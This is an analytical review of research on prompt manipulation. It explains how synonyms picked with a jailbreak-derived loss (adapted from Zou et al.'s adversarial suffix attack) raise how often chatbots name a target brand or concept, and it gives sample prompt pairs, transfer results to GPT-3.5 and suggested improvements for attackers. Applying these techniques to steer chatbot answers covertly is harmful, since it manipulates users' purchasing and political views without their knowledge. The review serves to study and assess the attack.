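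Scoring all 6,144 candidates by their actual mention rates would take much longer than using the loss, which requires no responses. At 1,000 responses per candidate, a single prompt would require more than six million responses.

### The loss function

The team adapted its loss from a well-known jailbreak that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The jailbreak targets models trained to refuse harmful requests. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the method finds a suffix that attackers can add to a wide range of queries to get objectionable content. Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson worked on both attacks.

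Zou and colleagues wanted the model to begin its reply with one fixed sequence of tokens. Their loss is

$$\ell(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Here $x_{1:n}$ is the prompt, which is $n$ tokens long, and $x_{n+1:n+H}$ is the desired sequence of $H$ tokens that should follow it. The vertical bar means "given". The model produces one token at a time, so the probability of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

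$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

The name of the grocery chain Trader Joe's can be treated as two tokens. If "Trader" has a 10% chance of coming first and "Joe's" has a 90% chance of following it, the full name has a 9% chance.

The minus sign makes the loss fall as the probability rises. The logarithm turns a product of small numbers into a sum, which is easier for a computer to handle. The logarithm does not affect the ranking, so the candidate with the lowest loss always has the highest probability.

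Zou and colleagues found their suffix using gradients, which indicate how the loss would respond to a small change in the input. Computing gradients requires the model's weights, and the search can draw on any token in the vocabulary, including strings that no person would write. Lin and colleagues used the same loss without gradients. They had only a few thousand candidates to compare, so they needed only the model's logits.

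They also had to change the formula, because a target concept can have several target words. Their version replaces the single desired sequence with a set $T$ of acceptable ones:

$$\ell(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x_{n+1:n+H} \in T \mid x_{1:n})$$

The loss is now low if any member of $T$ is likely to come next. If no member of $T$ is the beginning of another, the probability inside the logarithm is the sum of the members' probabilities. (If $T$ contained both "Apple" and "Apple MacBook", the sum would count replies that begin with "Apple MacBook" twice.) The members may differ in length, so $H$ is not really fixed.

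For a small example, let $T$ = {"MacBook", "Apple"} and suppose the dictionary allows only three versions of a laptop prompt. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Candidate prompt | "MacBook" next | "Apple" next | Either next | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you recommend the best laptop? | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 3.22 |
| Can you suggest the best laptop? | 4.5% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.81 |
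| Can you suggest the premier laptop? | 2.0% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.41 |

The program would choose the prompt with "suggest" and "premier", which has the lowest loss, 2.41. The older formula, with "MacBook" as its only sequence, would have chosen "Can you suggest the best laptop?", because "MacBook" is most likely there, at 4.5%. An attacker working for Apple would then have had a prompt with a 6% chance that one of the two names comes next, instead of 9%.

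The program can also make the target words less likely, by keeping the candidate prompt with the highest loss. The team did this partly to check that its code worked. It also points out that a well-meaning prompt provider could use this version to offset a model's existing bias towards a brand. A government that expects to be named as the worst polluter could use it to make that answer less likely.

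### Why a low loss does not guarantee more mentions

The loss depends only on what comes immediately after the prompt, but a mention anywhere in the first 64 tokens counts. For example, a chatbot may begin with "The right laptop depends on your budget" and recommend a MacBook in the next sentence.

The laptop example can show how far the two measures may diverge, again with invented numbers. Suppose that the prompt with "premier" gets a reply that opens with a target word 9% of the time, and that 20% of the remaining replies name Apple later. Its mention rate is

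$$0.09 + 0.91 \times 0.20 = 27.2\%$$

Now suppose that the base prompt gets such an opening only 4% of the time, but that 40% of its remaining replies name Apple later:

$$0.04 + 0.96 \times 0.40 = 42.4\%$$

The prompt with "premier" has a lower loss than the base prompt, but the base prompt produces far more mentions. The attack would have backfired, and the attacker would find out only by sampling responses.

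Computing the mention rate exactly would require adding up the probabilities of every possible 64-token reply, which is infeasible, so the loss serves as a quick substitute. Lin and colleagues report that prompts with a lower loss were more likely to mention a target word within 64 tokens. But the loss is a rough proxy, and if it often selects the wrong candidate, that may partly explain why the average rise was so much smaller than the largest one.

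The team emphasized early words because it expected users to see and remember the brands at the start of a response, and its user study later supported this. Limiting each response to 64 tokens also saved computing time and avoided the repetitive text that some of the Llama models produced.

An attacker could probably improve the method easily. They could compute the loss after a typical opening, such as "I would suggest the", where a brand name is a natural next word. They could also use the loss only to shortlist candidates, then sample responses to the best 20 or so. Lin and colleagues describe their procedure as an example of what the threat model permits and accept that stronger ones may exist.

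### Choosing a prompt without logits

An attacker without access to logits cannot compute the loss but can still use the same candidate prompts, because the synonym dictionary does not depend on the model. The attacker could pick a candidate at random, although Lin and colleagues expect that finding a good one this way would take several tries. A more thorough method is to sample responses to every candidate and keep the prompt with the highest mention rate.

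Chance makes it hard to identify the best candidate by sampling responses. Suppose that all 6,144 candidates had the same true mention rate of 30%, so the choice of synonyms made no difference, and that the attacker sampled 40 responses to each, or 245,760 in total. The luckiest candidate would typically score about 23 mentions out of 40, or 57.5%, and would appear to work very well. The attacker would have to test the leading candidates again on fresh responses to find out whether any was really better. The loss does not have this problem because it comes directly from the model's probabilities, without sampling.

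An attacker may find it easier to start with fewer and more varied prompts. Before turning to synonyms, Lin and colleagues considered an attacker who collects paraphrases of a question, samples responses to each and keeps the paraphrase that produces the most mentions of the target concept. This requires neither logits nor a dictionary, but someone has to read every paraphrase to check that it still means the same thing and would not look odd to a user. The team considered this too slow for testing large numbers of paraphrases. With three to ten per product category, as in their own data, the reading would take a few minutes.

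## How far synonyms moved the mention rate in tests

Lin and colleagues tested both the handful of paraphrases and the automatic synonym search on the same six small open-weight models. Five have seven or eight billion parameters, and the Qwen model has half a billion. The team collected 1,000 responses from each model to each of the 524 base prompts and each of the 2,207 perturbed prompts that the search had picked for that model. This comes to more than 16 million responses of up to 64 tokens each.

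The team chose to collect 1,000 responses per prompt based on the pilot. Earlier studies of bias in language models had collected up to 100, but they sorted responses into two groups, such as "he" and "she", while a shopping question can have half a dozen plausible brands as answers. The team thought the pilot's batches of 500 agreed closely enough, but doubled the sample anyway.

### Paraphrases

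For each target concept, the team measured the gap between the highest and lowest mention rates across all the paraphrases in its category. The average gap for brands ranged from 3.6 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the model. For societal concepts, it ranged from 5.9 to 25.2. The largest single gaps were 100 points for a brand and 99.8 for a societal concept.

The 100-point gap appeared in Gemma's responses to prompts about pressure cookers. Gemma never mentioned the brand Instant Pot within 64 tokens when the prompt began "I'm curious to know your preference", and always did when it began "Can you recommend the ultimate pressure cooker". Switching from the first opening to the second also raised the mention rate for Dyson from 0.1% to 100% in prompts about vacuum cleaners. On the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the same switch raised the rate for KitchenAid from 20.6% to 74.6% in prompts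 about kitchen mixers. A chatbot asked for its preference may spend its first sentences explaining that it has none, and so name a brand too late to be counted. But the preference opening doesn't always lower the mention rate. The Mistral model mentioned Google's email service in 95.5% of responses to a prompt with that opening, and in none of its responses to a differently worded prompt.

Some of the gap could also come from the different details in the requests. The successful vacuum prompt mentions attachments and a HEPA filter, while the unsuccessful one mentions versatile design and various surfaces.

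Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest also exaggerates the effect of wording. If six paraphrases all had a true mention rate of 30%, chance alone would put about 3.7 points between the highest and lowest measured rates, which is as large as the smallest average for brands. This comparison is rough, because chance differences are much smaller for rarely mentioned brands, but it is a reason not to read much into the smallest averages. Chance cannot explain an average of 18.6 or 25.2 points.

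### Average gains from synonyms

Synonyms had a much smaller effect on average. Between the base and perturbed prompts, the mention rate rose by an average of 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points for brands, depending on the model, and by 0.26 to 1.68 points for societal concepts. The largest average increase for brands amounts to about 20 more mentions per 1,000 responses.

Part of the contrast with paraphrases comes from how the team calculated the two figures. The paraphrase figure is the gap between the best and worst of several prompts, so it can't be negative. The synonym figure uses only one perturbed prompt for each combination of base prompt and concept, which the program chose by its loss before anyone had counted mentions. Decreases in the mention rate also offset increases in this figure.

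The averages also leave out many pairs, because they cover only those in which the base prompt produced the target concept in 0.1% to 50% of responses. An upper limit is reasonable because a brand that already appears in nearly every response has little room to rise. The lower limit removes brands that never appeared, and there may have been many of them. Across the laptop prompts, Gemma named Dell in 40% of responses and Mac in 26%, but HP, Lenovo, Asus, Acer and Chromebook in none. The averages give no evidence that synonyms would help a brand that never appeared.

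The upper limit may have inflated the averages through regression to the mean. Suppose one brand has a mention rate of 60% under most wordings but 45% under one, and another has 45% under most wordings but 60% under one. The first brand's 45% prompt counts towards the average, and almost any change of words would raise its rate. The second brand's 60% prompt is excluded, although almost any change would lower its rate. The lower limit has the opposite effect, because a brand that normally scores zero enters the average only through a wording that happened to produce a mention. It isn't clear which effect was larger, and with averages this small, a few tenths of a point would matter.

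Lin and colleagues acknowledge that not every pair improved, but they don't report how many pairs did. An average gain of two points could mean that every pair rose by two points, or that one pair in 25 rose by 50 points while the others stayed the same. The second pattern would suit an attacker far better, since prompt providers can test their prompts and discard the ones that don't work. The size of the largest gains suggests that the results are closer to the second pattern.

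### The largest gains

The largest gain from synonyms was 78.3 percentage points. The team doesn't print the two prompts behind it, but it does print one pair for each model:

| Model | Target concept | Words replaced | Base prompt | Perturbed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Samsung (televisions) | best → ultimate, recommend → suggest, additional → extra | 31.1% | 83.9% |
| Mistral | Levi's (jeans) | recommend → suggest, ultimate → greatest, diverse → dissimilar, suitable → appropriate, various → dissimilar | 25.1% | 63.5% |
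| Llama 3, instruction-tuned | Xbox (game consoles) | ultimate → superior, diverse → dissimilar, suitable → appropriate | 18.9% | 51.8% |
| Llama 2 | Canon (cameras) | optimal → superior, innovative → advanced | 35.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama 3, not instruction-tuned | HTC (VR headsets) | optimal → superior, perfect → ideal, innovative → sophisticated | 39.4% | 66.8% |
| Qwen | Canon (cameras) | best → premier | 29.4% | 50.3% |

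All six are shopping prompts. For the societal topics, the team gives some of the questions, such as the one about the space race, but never shows a prompt both before and after replacement. Readers therefore can't judge whether the replacements kept the meaning of those questions.

In the Xbox pair, the perturbed prompt raised the mention rate by 32.9 points within the first 64 tokens and by 55.9 points in longer responses, so the measured effect depended heavily on response length. The pair is a poor example of synonym substitution, however, because the perturbed prompt includes the phrase "dissimilar gaming options", which few people would write. The team attributes the change to two replacements, "superior" and "dissimilar", but the printed prompts show a third, "appropriate" for "suitable". Because all three words changed at once, nobody can tell from this pair which of them mattered.

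The team used a sentence encoder to check for changes of meaning. The synonym pairs scored close to the maximum similarity of 1, well above the paraphrases. The pairs with the biggest gains also did not have the lowest scores, and the team concluded that differences in meaning were not driving the results. But Chiang and Lee had found that sentence encoders hardly distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so a high score doesn't establish that "dissimilar" means "diverse". It is safer to rely on pairs in which every replacement is reasonable. The television pair comes close to that, and it has the largest gain in the table.

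### What chance alone would produce

Two measured rates will differ a little even if the prompts behind them have exactly the same true rate. The standard error gives the typical size of that accidental difference. With 1,000 responses to each prompt, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{1000} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{1000}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true mention rates of the two prompts. It is largest when both are 50%, at about 2.2 percentage points.

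Among thousands of pairs, some will also show large gains by chance. If synonyms made no difference, the largest gain among 2,207 pairs would typically be about three and a half standard errors, or nearly 8 points. Among the 13,242 pairs on all six models, it would be about 9. Even the smallest gain in the table, Qwen's 20.9 points, is more than twice that, so these prompts did change how often those models named those brands. But they are the best cases out of thousands, and an attacker can't use them to predict the effect of the next prompt.

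Averaging over many pairs makes the error much smaller. If about 1,000 of the 1,809 brand pairs fell within the limits of 0.1% and 50%, the sampling error in the average would be at most 0.07 points, and even the lowest brand average, 0.43, would be much larger than that. The societal results are less certain because there were only 398 pairs per model. If half of them fell within the limits, the error could be as large as 0.16 points, and the lowest average, 0.26, would then be less than two standard errors from zero.

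By the same arithmetic, the average shift is much harder to detect than the extreme ones. A researcher would need more than 8,000 responses to each prompt for an 80% chance of confirming a rise from 30% to 32%, but only about ten to each of the Samsung prompts. Żatuchin reached a similar conclusion by simulation for a different measure, the number of brands per answer. Five runs were enough to detect even a large difference less than a fifth of the time, and detecting one 80% of the time took 15 to 25 runs.

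### The missing comparison with random synonyms

Apart from sampling error, changing a few words will usually move the mention rate somewhat, up or down, even if nobody chose the words for that purpose. A test of whether the loss picks good prompts would compare its picks with versions of the same base prompts that have randomly chosen synonyms. Lin and colleagues report no such comparison.

The average gains may therefore not all come from choosing synonyms by the loss. They would if random synonyms left the mention rate unchanged on average. But if random synonyms also raised it by a point or so, which regression to the mean could cause, the loss would have contributed little, and an attacker would have to find good prompts by sampling responses. This doubt doesn't affect the large gains, because a prompt that gets Samsung into 83.9% of responses is just as useful to an attacker who found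 it by accident.

The closest test to a control was the reverse attack, in which the program kept the candidate with the highest loss. When the team ran it on the product prompts, mention rates fell on all six models. The average fall within the first 64 tokens ranged from 0.19 to 3.10 percentage points across models. It was somewhat larger when the team counted fewer tokens, at 0.31 to 5.47 points, which fits a loss that depends only on what comes right after the prompt. The largest single fall ranged from 10.1 to 98.2 points, depending on the model.

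The same dictionary raised mention rates when the program minimised the loss and lowered them when it maximised the loss. This is decent evidence that the loss gives the search some direction, but it would be stronger if the two averages covered the same pairs. The figures for the reverse attack include only brands that the base prompt produced in at least 5% of responses, with no upper limit, so some were presumably near 100% and could hardly rise. The figures for the gains exclude every brand above 50%. Random synonyms might therefore have produced a small average fall in the first group and a small average rise in the second. Comparing the lowest-loss and highest-loss versions of the same base prompts would remove this problem and need no new data for brands.

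### Temperature and the number of words replaced

The main experiments used each model's default temperature, which is 0.7 for Gemma. When the team repeated the brand tests on Gemma at 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, the average and largest gains were both higher at lower temperatures. With paraphrases, very large gaps became less common as the temperature rose.

This follows from the formula that turns logits into probabilities. In the invented example with LG, Samsung and Sony, the new wording raised Samsung's logit from 1 to 2.5, past LG's 2. At a temperature of 1, this adds about 35 percentage points to Samsung's share. At 0.7 it adds 47, and at 0.3 it adds 81, because a low temperature gives most of the probability to the token with the highest logit. If LG's logit remains the highest, lowering the temperature doesn't increase the effect in this way. Raising Samsung's logit from 1 to 1.2 adds about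 four points at a temperature of 1 and only three at 0.3. Low temperatures should therefore increase the effect most for prompts in which two brands are nearly tied.

This makes the temperature of the victim's chatbot important to an attacker, who usually can't control it. Temperatures are not strictly comparable between models, so Gemma's results can't be applied directly to a service that runs at 1, but they suggest that gains measured at a low temperature would shrink at a higher one.

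Replacing more words didn't reliably produce a larger gain. The perturbed prompts differed from their base prompts by at most seven words, and on some models the largest gain came from a prompt with fewer than seven replacements. Qwen's 20.9-point gain came from changing only "best" to "premier". The team compared only the largest gain for each number of replacements, which is unreliable because a group with more prompts is more likely to include an extreme case. Still, an attacker benefits if one replacement is enough, because a reader is less likely to notice it.

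### Transfer to GPT-3.5

Lin and colleagues also tested whether prompts found on open-weight models worked on two closed models from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. They used four of the six models as sources: Gemma, Llama 2 and the two forms of Llama 3. For each source, they took the brand pairs with the largest gains out of 1,809 and collected 1,000 complete responses to each prompt from the source model and both GPT models.

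Two of these pairs worked on both models, and each changes a single word:

| Change | Target concept | Source model | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ultimate" gas station → "premier" | Shell | Gemma: 10.3% → 57.4% | 41.7% → 90.1% |
| "superior" investment platform → "premier" | Fidelity | Llama 3, instruction-tuned: 48.9% → 79.3% | 21.9% → 56.7% |

The Shell prompt is also short: "Can you recommend the ultimate gas station for fueling up?" It is grammatical before and after the change, and no other word could be responsible for the difference. Together with the Fidelity pair, it is the best evidence in the study that one ordinary synonym can move a brand's mention rate by 30 points or more, even on a commercial model the attacker never searched.

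Most prompts didn't transfer nearly so well. To compare models, the team calculated the relative improvement for each pair, which is the gain divided by the base rate:

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{perturbed}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{base}}}$$

The team then computed the correlation between a source model's improvements and GPT's, where 1 means they rise in perfect proportion and 0 means they have no linear relation. The correlation was 0.86 between the instruction-tuned Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 0.44 between the same Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. Most other combinations were below 0.4, which the team regards as weak or no correlation.

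Relative improvement is an awkward measure to use in correlations because it depends heavily on the starting rate. The Shell pair gained 47 percentage points on Gemma and 48 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Gemma started from a lower rate, so its relative improvement was 457%, against 116% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A brand that rose from 0.1% to 2% would show a relative improvement of 1,900%, and one or two such cases can almost entirely determine a correlation. This could make the figure of 0.86 too high, but it could equally make some of the weak correlations too low.

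The team also checked whether the mention rates on two models moved in the same direction. They usually did for GPT-3.5 Turbo and either form of Llama 3. The team had chosen these prompt pairs because they worked well on the source model, so this means that most of them also raised the rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The best prompts from a suitable open-weight model are therefore worth trying for an attacker. The result doesn't show how well an average prompt would transfer, or how to tell in advance which open-weight model is suitable for a given chatbot.

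### How much the answers of newer chatbots vary

There appears to be no published replication of the attack on models from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know how far synonyms chosen to favour a brand can move its mention rate on a current chatbot. Several studies have measured how much the brands in chatbots' answers vary between runs and between prompt wordings, which at least shows how far an attacker might be able to move the rate.

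Even when the wording of a prompt stays the same, the lists of brands vary a great deal. In the SparkToro study, about 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search, according to Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time*. Search Engine Journal reports a total of 2,961 runs in November and December. The chance of getting the same brands in the same order was about one in 1,000, but some leading brands appeared in 60% to 90% of the answers to a given kind of question.

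Those two findings are compatible. If a chatbot drew on ten brands and included each in 70% of its answers, independently of the others, two answers would contain exactly the same brands less than once in 200 tries, even though each brand's mention rate was steady. On the measure Jack and colleagues used, the average overlap between two answers would be about 0.54. Changing lists therefore don't prevent an attacker from shifting a mention rate, but they make the shift harder for a single user to notice, because the user expects a different list each time.

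In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) found similar or lower overlaps. They put German-language questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode up to ten times each and compared answers from within 24 hours. The average overlap in brands was 0.48 for consumer electronics, 0.46 for telecommunications and 0.33 for sporting goods. In a separate collection that ran for about six weeks, answers from consecutive days overlapped by 0.45 to 0.59. Since the lists were no more alike within a day than between days, most of the variation probably comes from randomness in the systems and not from news or updates. Overlap also varied widely between prompts, averaging above 0.8 for some and below 0.2 for others.

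That last result affects how to interpret the closest recent test of rewording. Jack and colleagues found less overlap between answers to reworded prompts than between repeated runs of one prompt. But the two measurements used different sets of prompts, and the rewording test had only about 20 base prompts. If those prompts happened to have unstable answers, some of the gap is not due to wording. Even allowing for the small number of prompts, though, the team estimates the overlap for rewordings at 0.215 to 0.361, well below the 0.50 to 0.61 for repeated runs.

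Like Lin and colleagues, Jack and colleagues found that changing the request had more effect than changing the words. Rewordings that added or changed a detail, such as the country or the size of the buyer's company, had an overlap of only 0.135. Setting the models to reason for longer changed the overlap between rewordings by no more than 0.05. Jack and colleagues suggest that this is because a shopping question has no single correct answer for the extra reasoning to find. They give no separate figure for synonyms.

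Changing the type of question can move a mention rate by more than the average synonym does. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) covers 250 questions put to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity. The odds that a given brand would appear were 1.70 times as high for exploratory questions as for direct ones, and 0.73 times as high for comparison questions as for direct ones. At those odds, a 30% mention rate would rise to about 42% or fall to about 24%. A prompt provider could exploit this, but the user would be asking a visibly different kind of question.

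Other findings suggest that answers are more stable. In the SparkToro study, people wrote their own requests for headphone recommendations, and hardly any two were alike. Search Engine Land reports that Bose, Sony, Apple and Sennheiser still came up most of the time. The brands changed when the purpose changed, for example from gaming to podcasting.

Parikh tested two rewordings of the question "Can you recommend…?" on 14 current models, asking for a single brand each time. The most common answer across the models stayed the same in 34 to 36 of 39 product categories. Dropping the instruction to give only a name had more effect, changing the most common recommendation across his full set of 102 models in 31% of categories.

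Parikh's result is the best available reason to doubt that large effects are common on current models, at least for the brand that most of them name first. It doesn't rule out smaller effects. If a brand's share of the answers fell from 60% to 45% and its nearest rival's rose from 20% to 35%, the most common answer would not change, but the rival would have gained 15 points, enough to satisfy an attacker working for it. Parikh also didn't choose his rewordings to help any particular brand, whereas an attacker would try hundreds and keep the one that worked.

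## Why a synonym can change the answer

Nobody has fully explained why a chatbot names Shell so much more often when a user asks for the "premier" gas station instead of the "ultimate" one. Lin and colleagues discuss the question in only one paragraph. Other researchers have studied why small changes to a prompt alter a model's answers. Most of them used questions that have a right answer, but some of their findings also apply to brands.

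### Changes that carry no meaning

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts. One version might label its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", and another might put the labels in capitals or use a line break instead of a space. The team chose not to replace the labels with synonyms so that the meaning would stay the same.

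On 53 tasks with fixed sets of answers, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst of ten random prompt layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, on a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, was 76 points. The effect persisted in larger models and after instruction tuning, and a layout that worked well for one model often didn't for another. A model's answers can evidently change because of details, such as a line break, that don't alter what the user is asking for.

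Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for the cause inside the model. Each layer of a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the logits come from the last one. If two prompts with the same meaning have hidden states $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ that lie close together, then approximately

$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}} \log p(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)\| \cdot \|\mathbf{h}_1 - \mathbf{h}_0\|$$

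The left side is the change in the log-probability of the next token $y$. On the right, the first factor is how strongly that log-probability responds to small changes in the hidden state, and the second is the distance between the two hidden states. In a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, this distance grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last. By contrast, an image classifier that Liu and Chu examined mostly brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together.

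A high upper limit allows a large change in the answer but doesn't mean one will occur. Hidden states also tend to get larger from layer to layer, which would widen the distance anyway. Sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu forced the two hidden states to match at a chosen layer, but this is expected because the rest of the model then receives the same numbers.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that, in three models with seven or eight billion parameters, prompt pairs that produced different answers diverged at earlier layers than pairs that produced the same answer. This finding may explain why rewording matters at all, but it doesn't show which brand a model will favour when given a particular synonym.

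### Whether the scoring is at fault

Some of the reported sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark answers. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities a model gave to the permitted answers, without having it write a reply. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Under a rigid marking method like the one Sclar and colleagues used, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. When a second language model judged whether full replies were correct, the standard deviation in accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

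This objection is weaker when the researcher is counting brand names. Rigid marking fails when a correct answer is worded unexpectedly, but there are few ways to recommend Shell without writing "Shell". Lin and colleagues also counted product names such as "MacBook".

The fixed 64-token window can also affect the measured rate. If a synonym makes a model name Samsung in its second sentence instead of its fifth, the rate rises even if no more of the full answers name Samsung. This can't explain the Shell and Fidelity results, which come from complete responses.

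The reassuring figures from Hua and colleagues are also averages over many questions. When people marked the answers to 300 questions, 27% of the questions had answers that were right under some of the 12 templates and wrong under others. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, but an attacker needs only one question where the wording matters.

Open-ended requests also remain sensitive to wording under better scoring. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade the quality of answers and found differences between rewordings, especially for coding and creative tasks. Answers that drew on established knowledge, such as how to fix a computer problem, varied less. Some of the differences may come from inconsistent grading.

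Rewording can also change a model's answers to political questions. According to the research review in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), some paraphrases of statements from a political questionnaire reversed a model's position. In the studies it covers, larger models were generally more consistent, but rewording still affected them.

### Word association

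Lin and colleagues suggest that a synonym may work because it often appears near the brand in the model's training text. In their example, when a request for a streaming service contains "reliable", the models almost always recommend Netflix. The team says that people online often call Netflix reliable but say this less often about its competitors. As evidence, they link to three web pages about Netflix's reliability, one of them from the company's own engineering blog. They don't count how often "reliable" appears near each service in any training data.

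The team also says it could not find such a word, or combination of words, for every prompt on which the attack worked especially well. The published examples are hard to explain this way. "Premier" helped Shell, Fidelity and Canon, which have little in common, and "superior" helped Xbox, Canon and HTC. Each brand could have its own link with the word. Or "premier" may lead a model to favour well-known brands, or to name brands rather than give general advice. Lin and colleagues' attacker doesn't mind if rivals gain too, so their measure can't rule this out.

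There is independent evidence that words in a prompt can make related words more likely to appear in the answer. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage. When GPT-4o was given the text "He likes yellow. He works as a", it continued with "school bus driver". When asked for a recipe to make in a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes.

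The team wrote 109 prompts that each contained a concept, such as yellow, with no bearing on the answer. It paired each with a control prompt that left the concept out, such as "He works as a", and ran both on 13 models from the GPT and Llama families. A program then turned the concept and both answers into lists of numbers and measured which answer was closer in meaning to the concept. Each comparison received a score:

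$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer to the test prompt is closer} \\ 0 & \text{if the answer to the control prompt is closer} \\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equally close} \end{cases}$$

The Leak-Rate is the average score as a percentage. If the concept had no influence, each answer would be closer about half the time, and the Leak-Rate would be 50%. The rates ranged from 61.2% to 85.5%, depending on the model and on which of three methods measured closeness.

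A Leak-Rate of 75% can mean that the concept affected only half of the answers and the other half were coin tosses. Two people who did not know the study's purpose also compared answers from the largest instruction-tuned Llama 3 model. Their judgements gave a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, somewhat below the automatic figures for that model (71.2% to 77.3%) but well above chance.

Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than versions without instruction tuning. On one measure, tuning raised the leakage rate of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 69.6% to 78.1%. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards specific, informative answers, and that a model can make an answer specific by using whatever the prompt happens to contain. The Llama models also generally leaked more at lower temperatures, and Lin and colleagues found larger gains from synonyms at lower temperatures too.

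A model might use "he likes koalas" as a clue about the person. To test this, *Guilt by Association* (2026) assigned the concept to somebody else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Leakage persisted across a set of 246 concept prompts, so at least part of it doesn't depend on the concept describing the person the prompt asks about.

Newer and larger models may not be safer in this respect. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Smilga in which larger models leaked more, although larger models usually handle paraphrases better.

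Still, semantic leakage supports the Netflix explanation only indirectly. Gonen and colleagues deliberately chose concepts with strong associations and compared prompts with and without each concept. An attacker replaces one mild adjective with another, and "premier" has a much weaker link to gas stations than "yellow" has to school buses.

### Near-ties

A weak association can still have a large effect if the model was close to undecided. Suppose that a model's next token must be one of two brand names, A or B, and that the temperature is 1. The formula for turning logits into probabilities then reduces to a logistic curve:

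$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)}}$$

The curve is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. If a synonym raises A's logit and leaves B's unchanged, the effect on A's rate depends on where A started:

| A's rate before | Logit raised by 0.2 | Logit raised by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 23.4% | 40.5% |
| 50% | 55.0% | 73.1% |
| 80% | 83.0% | 91.6% |
| 98% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

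Raising the logit by 1 adds 23 percentage points to a brand's probability if it starts at 50%, but only about three points if it starts at 2% and one if it starts at 98%. For small changes, the gain is roughly $p_A(1-p_A)$ times the rise in the logit, so a brand at 50% gains about 13 times as much as a brand at 2%. Many prompts probably had one clear favourite, which would help explain why the average gain from synonyms was so far below the largest.

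Evidence from questions with fixed answers fits this account. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on French questions with accents and apostrophes removed or typing errors added. Even the heavier edits, which altered at most about 10% of the words, lowered no model's accuracy by more than 1.79 percentage points on average. The answers that changed were concentrated among questions where the model's top two options had been closest in probability. Zhuo and colleagues likewise found that models were less sensitive to rewording when they gave the correct answer a higher probability. Neither study tested brand recommendations, and Yu and colleagues used misspellings, not synonyms.

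Near-ties alone can't account for the biggest gains. The odds of a mention are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Raising a logit by 1 at a temperature of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. The largest gain that Lin and colleagues measured, 78.3 points, requires multiplying the odds by at least 67, even from the most favourable starting rate. A shift that large could build up over several tokens, since an early change in a reply affects everything after it.

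Odds also make it easier to compare the two prompt pairs that worked on both an open-weight model and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Replacing "ultimate" with "premier" multiplied the odds of naming Shell by about 12 on Gemma and 13 on GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though the starting rates were very different. Replacing "superior" with "premier" multiplied the odds of naming Fidelity by 4.0 on Llama 3 and 4.7 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Such close agreement would be surprising if each effect were a quirk of one model. It suggests a shared cause, perhaps similar training text or a real difference in meaning between the words, although Lin and colleagues singled out these pairs because they worked so well.

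### Steering with unrelated or indirect text

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether text with no apparent connection to a task could control the answer. They had a language model write system prompts about other subjects, such as a persona or a ritual, and used a filter to reject any that contained words from the task. They tested 24 of these prompts, had the model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. The search needed only the target model's answers, not its logits.

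One goal was to make models choose option A in multiple-choice tests. On one test, a small Llama model chose it 35.2% of the time when told to always pick the first answer, but 81.5% of the time with an indirect prompt from the search. Across all the goals, tests and models, the indirect prompts beat the direct command in 23 of 36 comparisons. But on the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, they did far worse at producing prime numbers (15.4% against 65.7% for the command).

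The comparison also favours the indirect prompts, because they were the best found by a search, while each direct command was a single sentence that nobody had tried to improve. For the option A prompts, the team had asked for themes of primacy. These prompts avoided mentioning the task but were still about being first, so their success looks much like semantic leakage.

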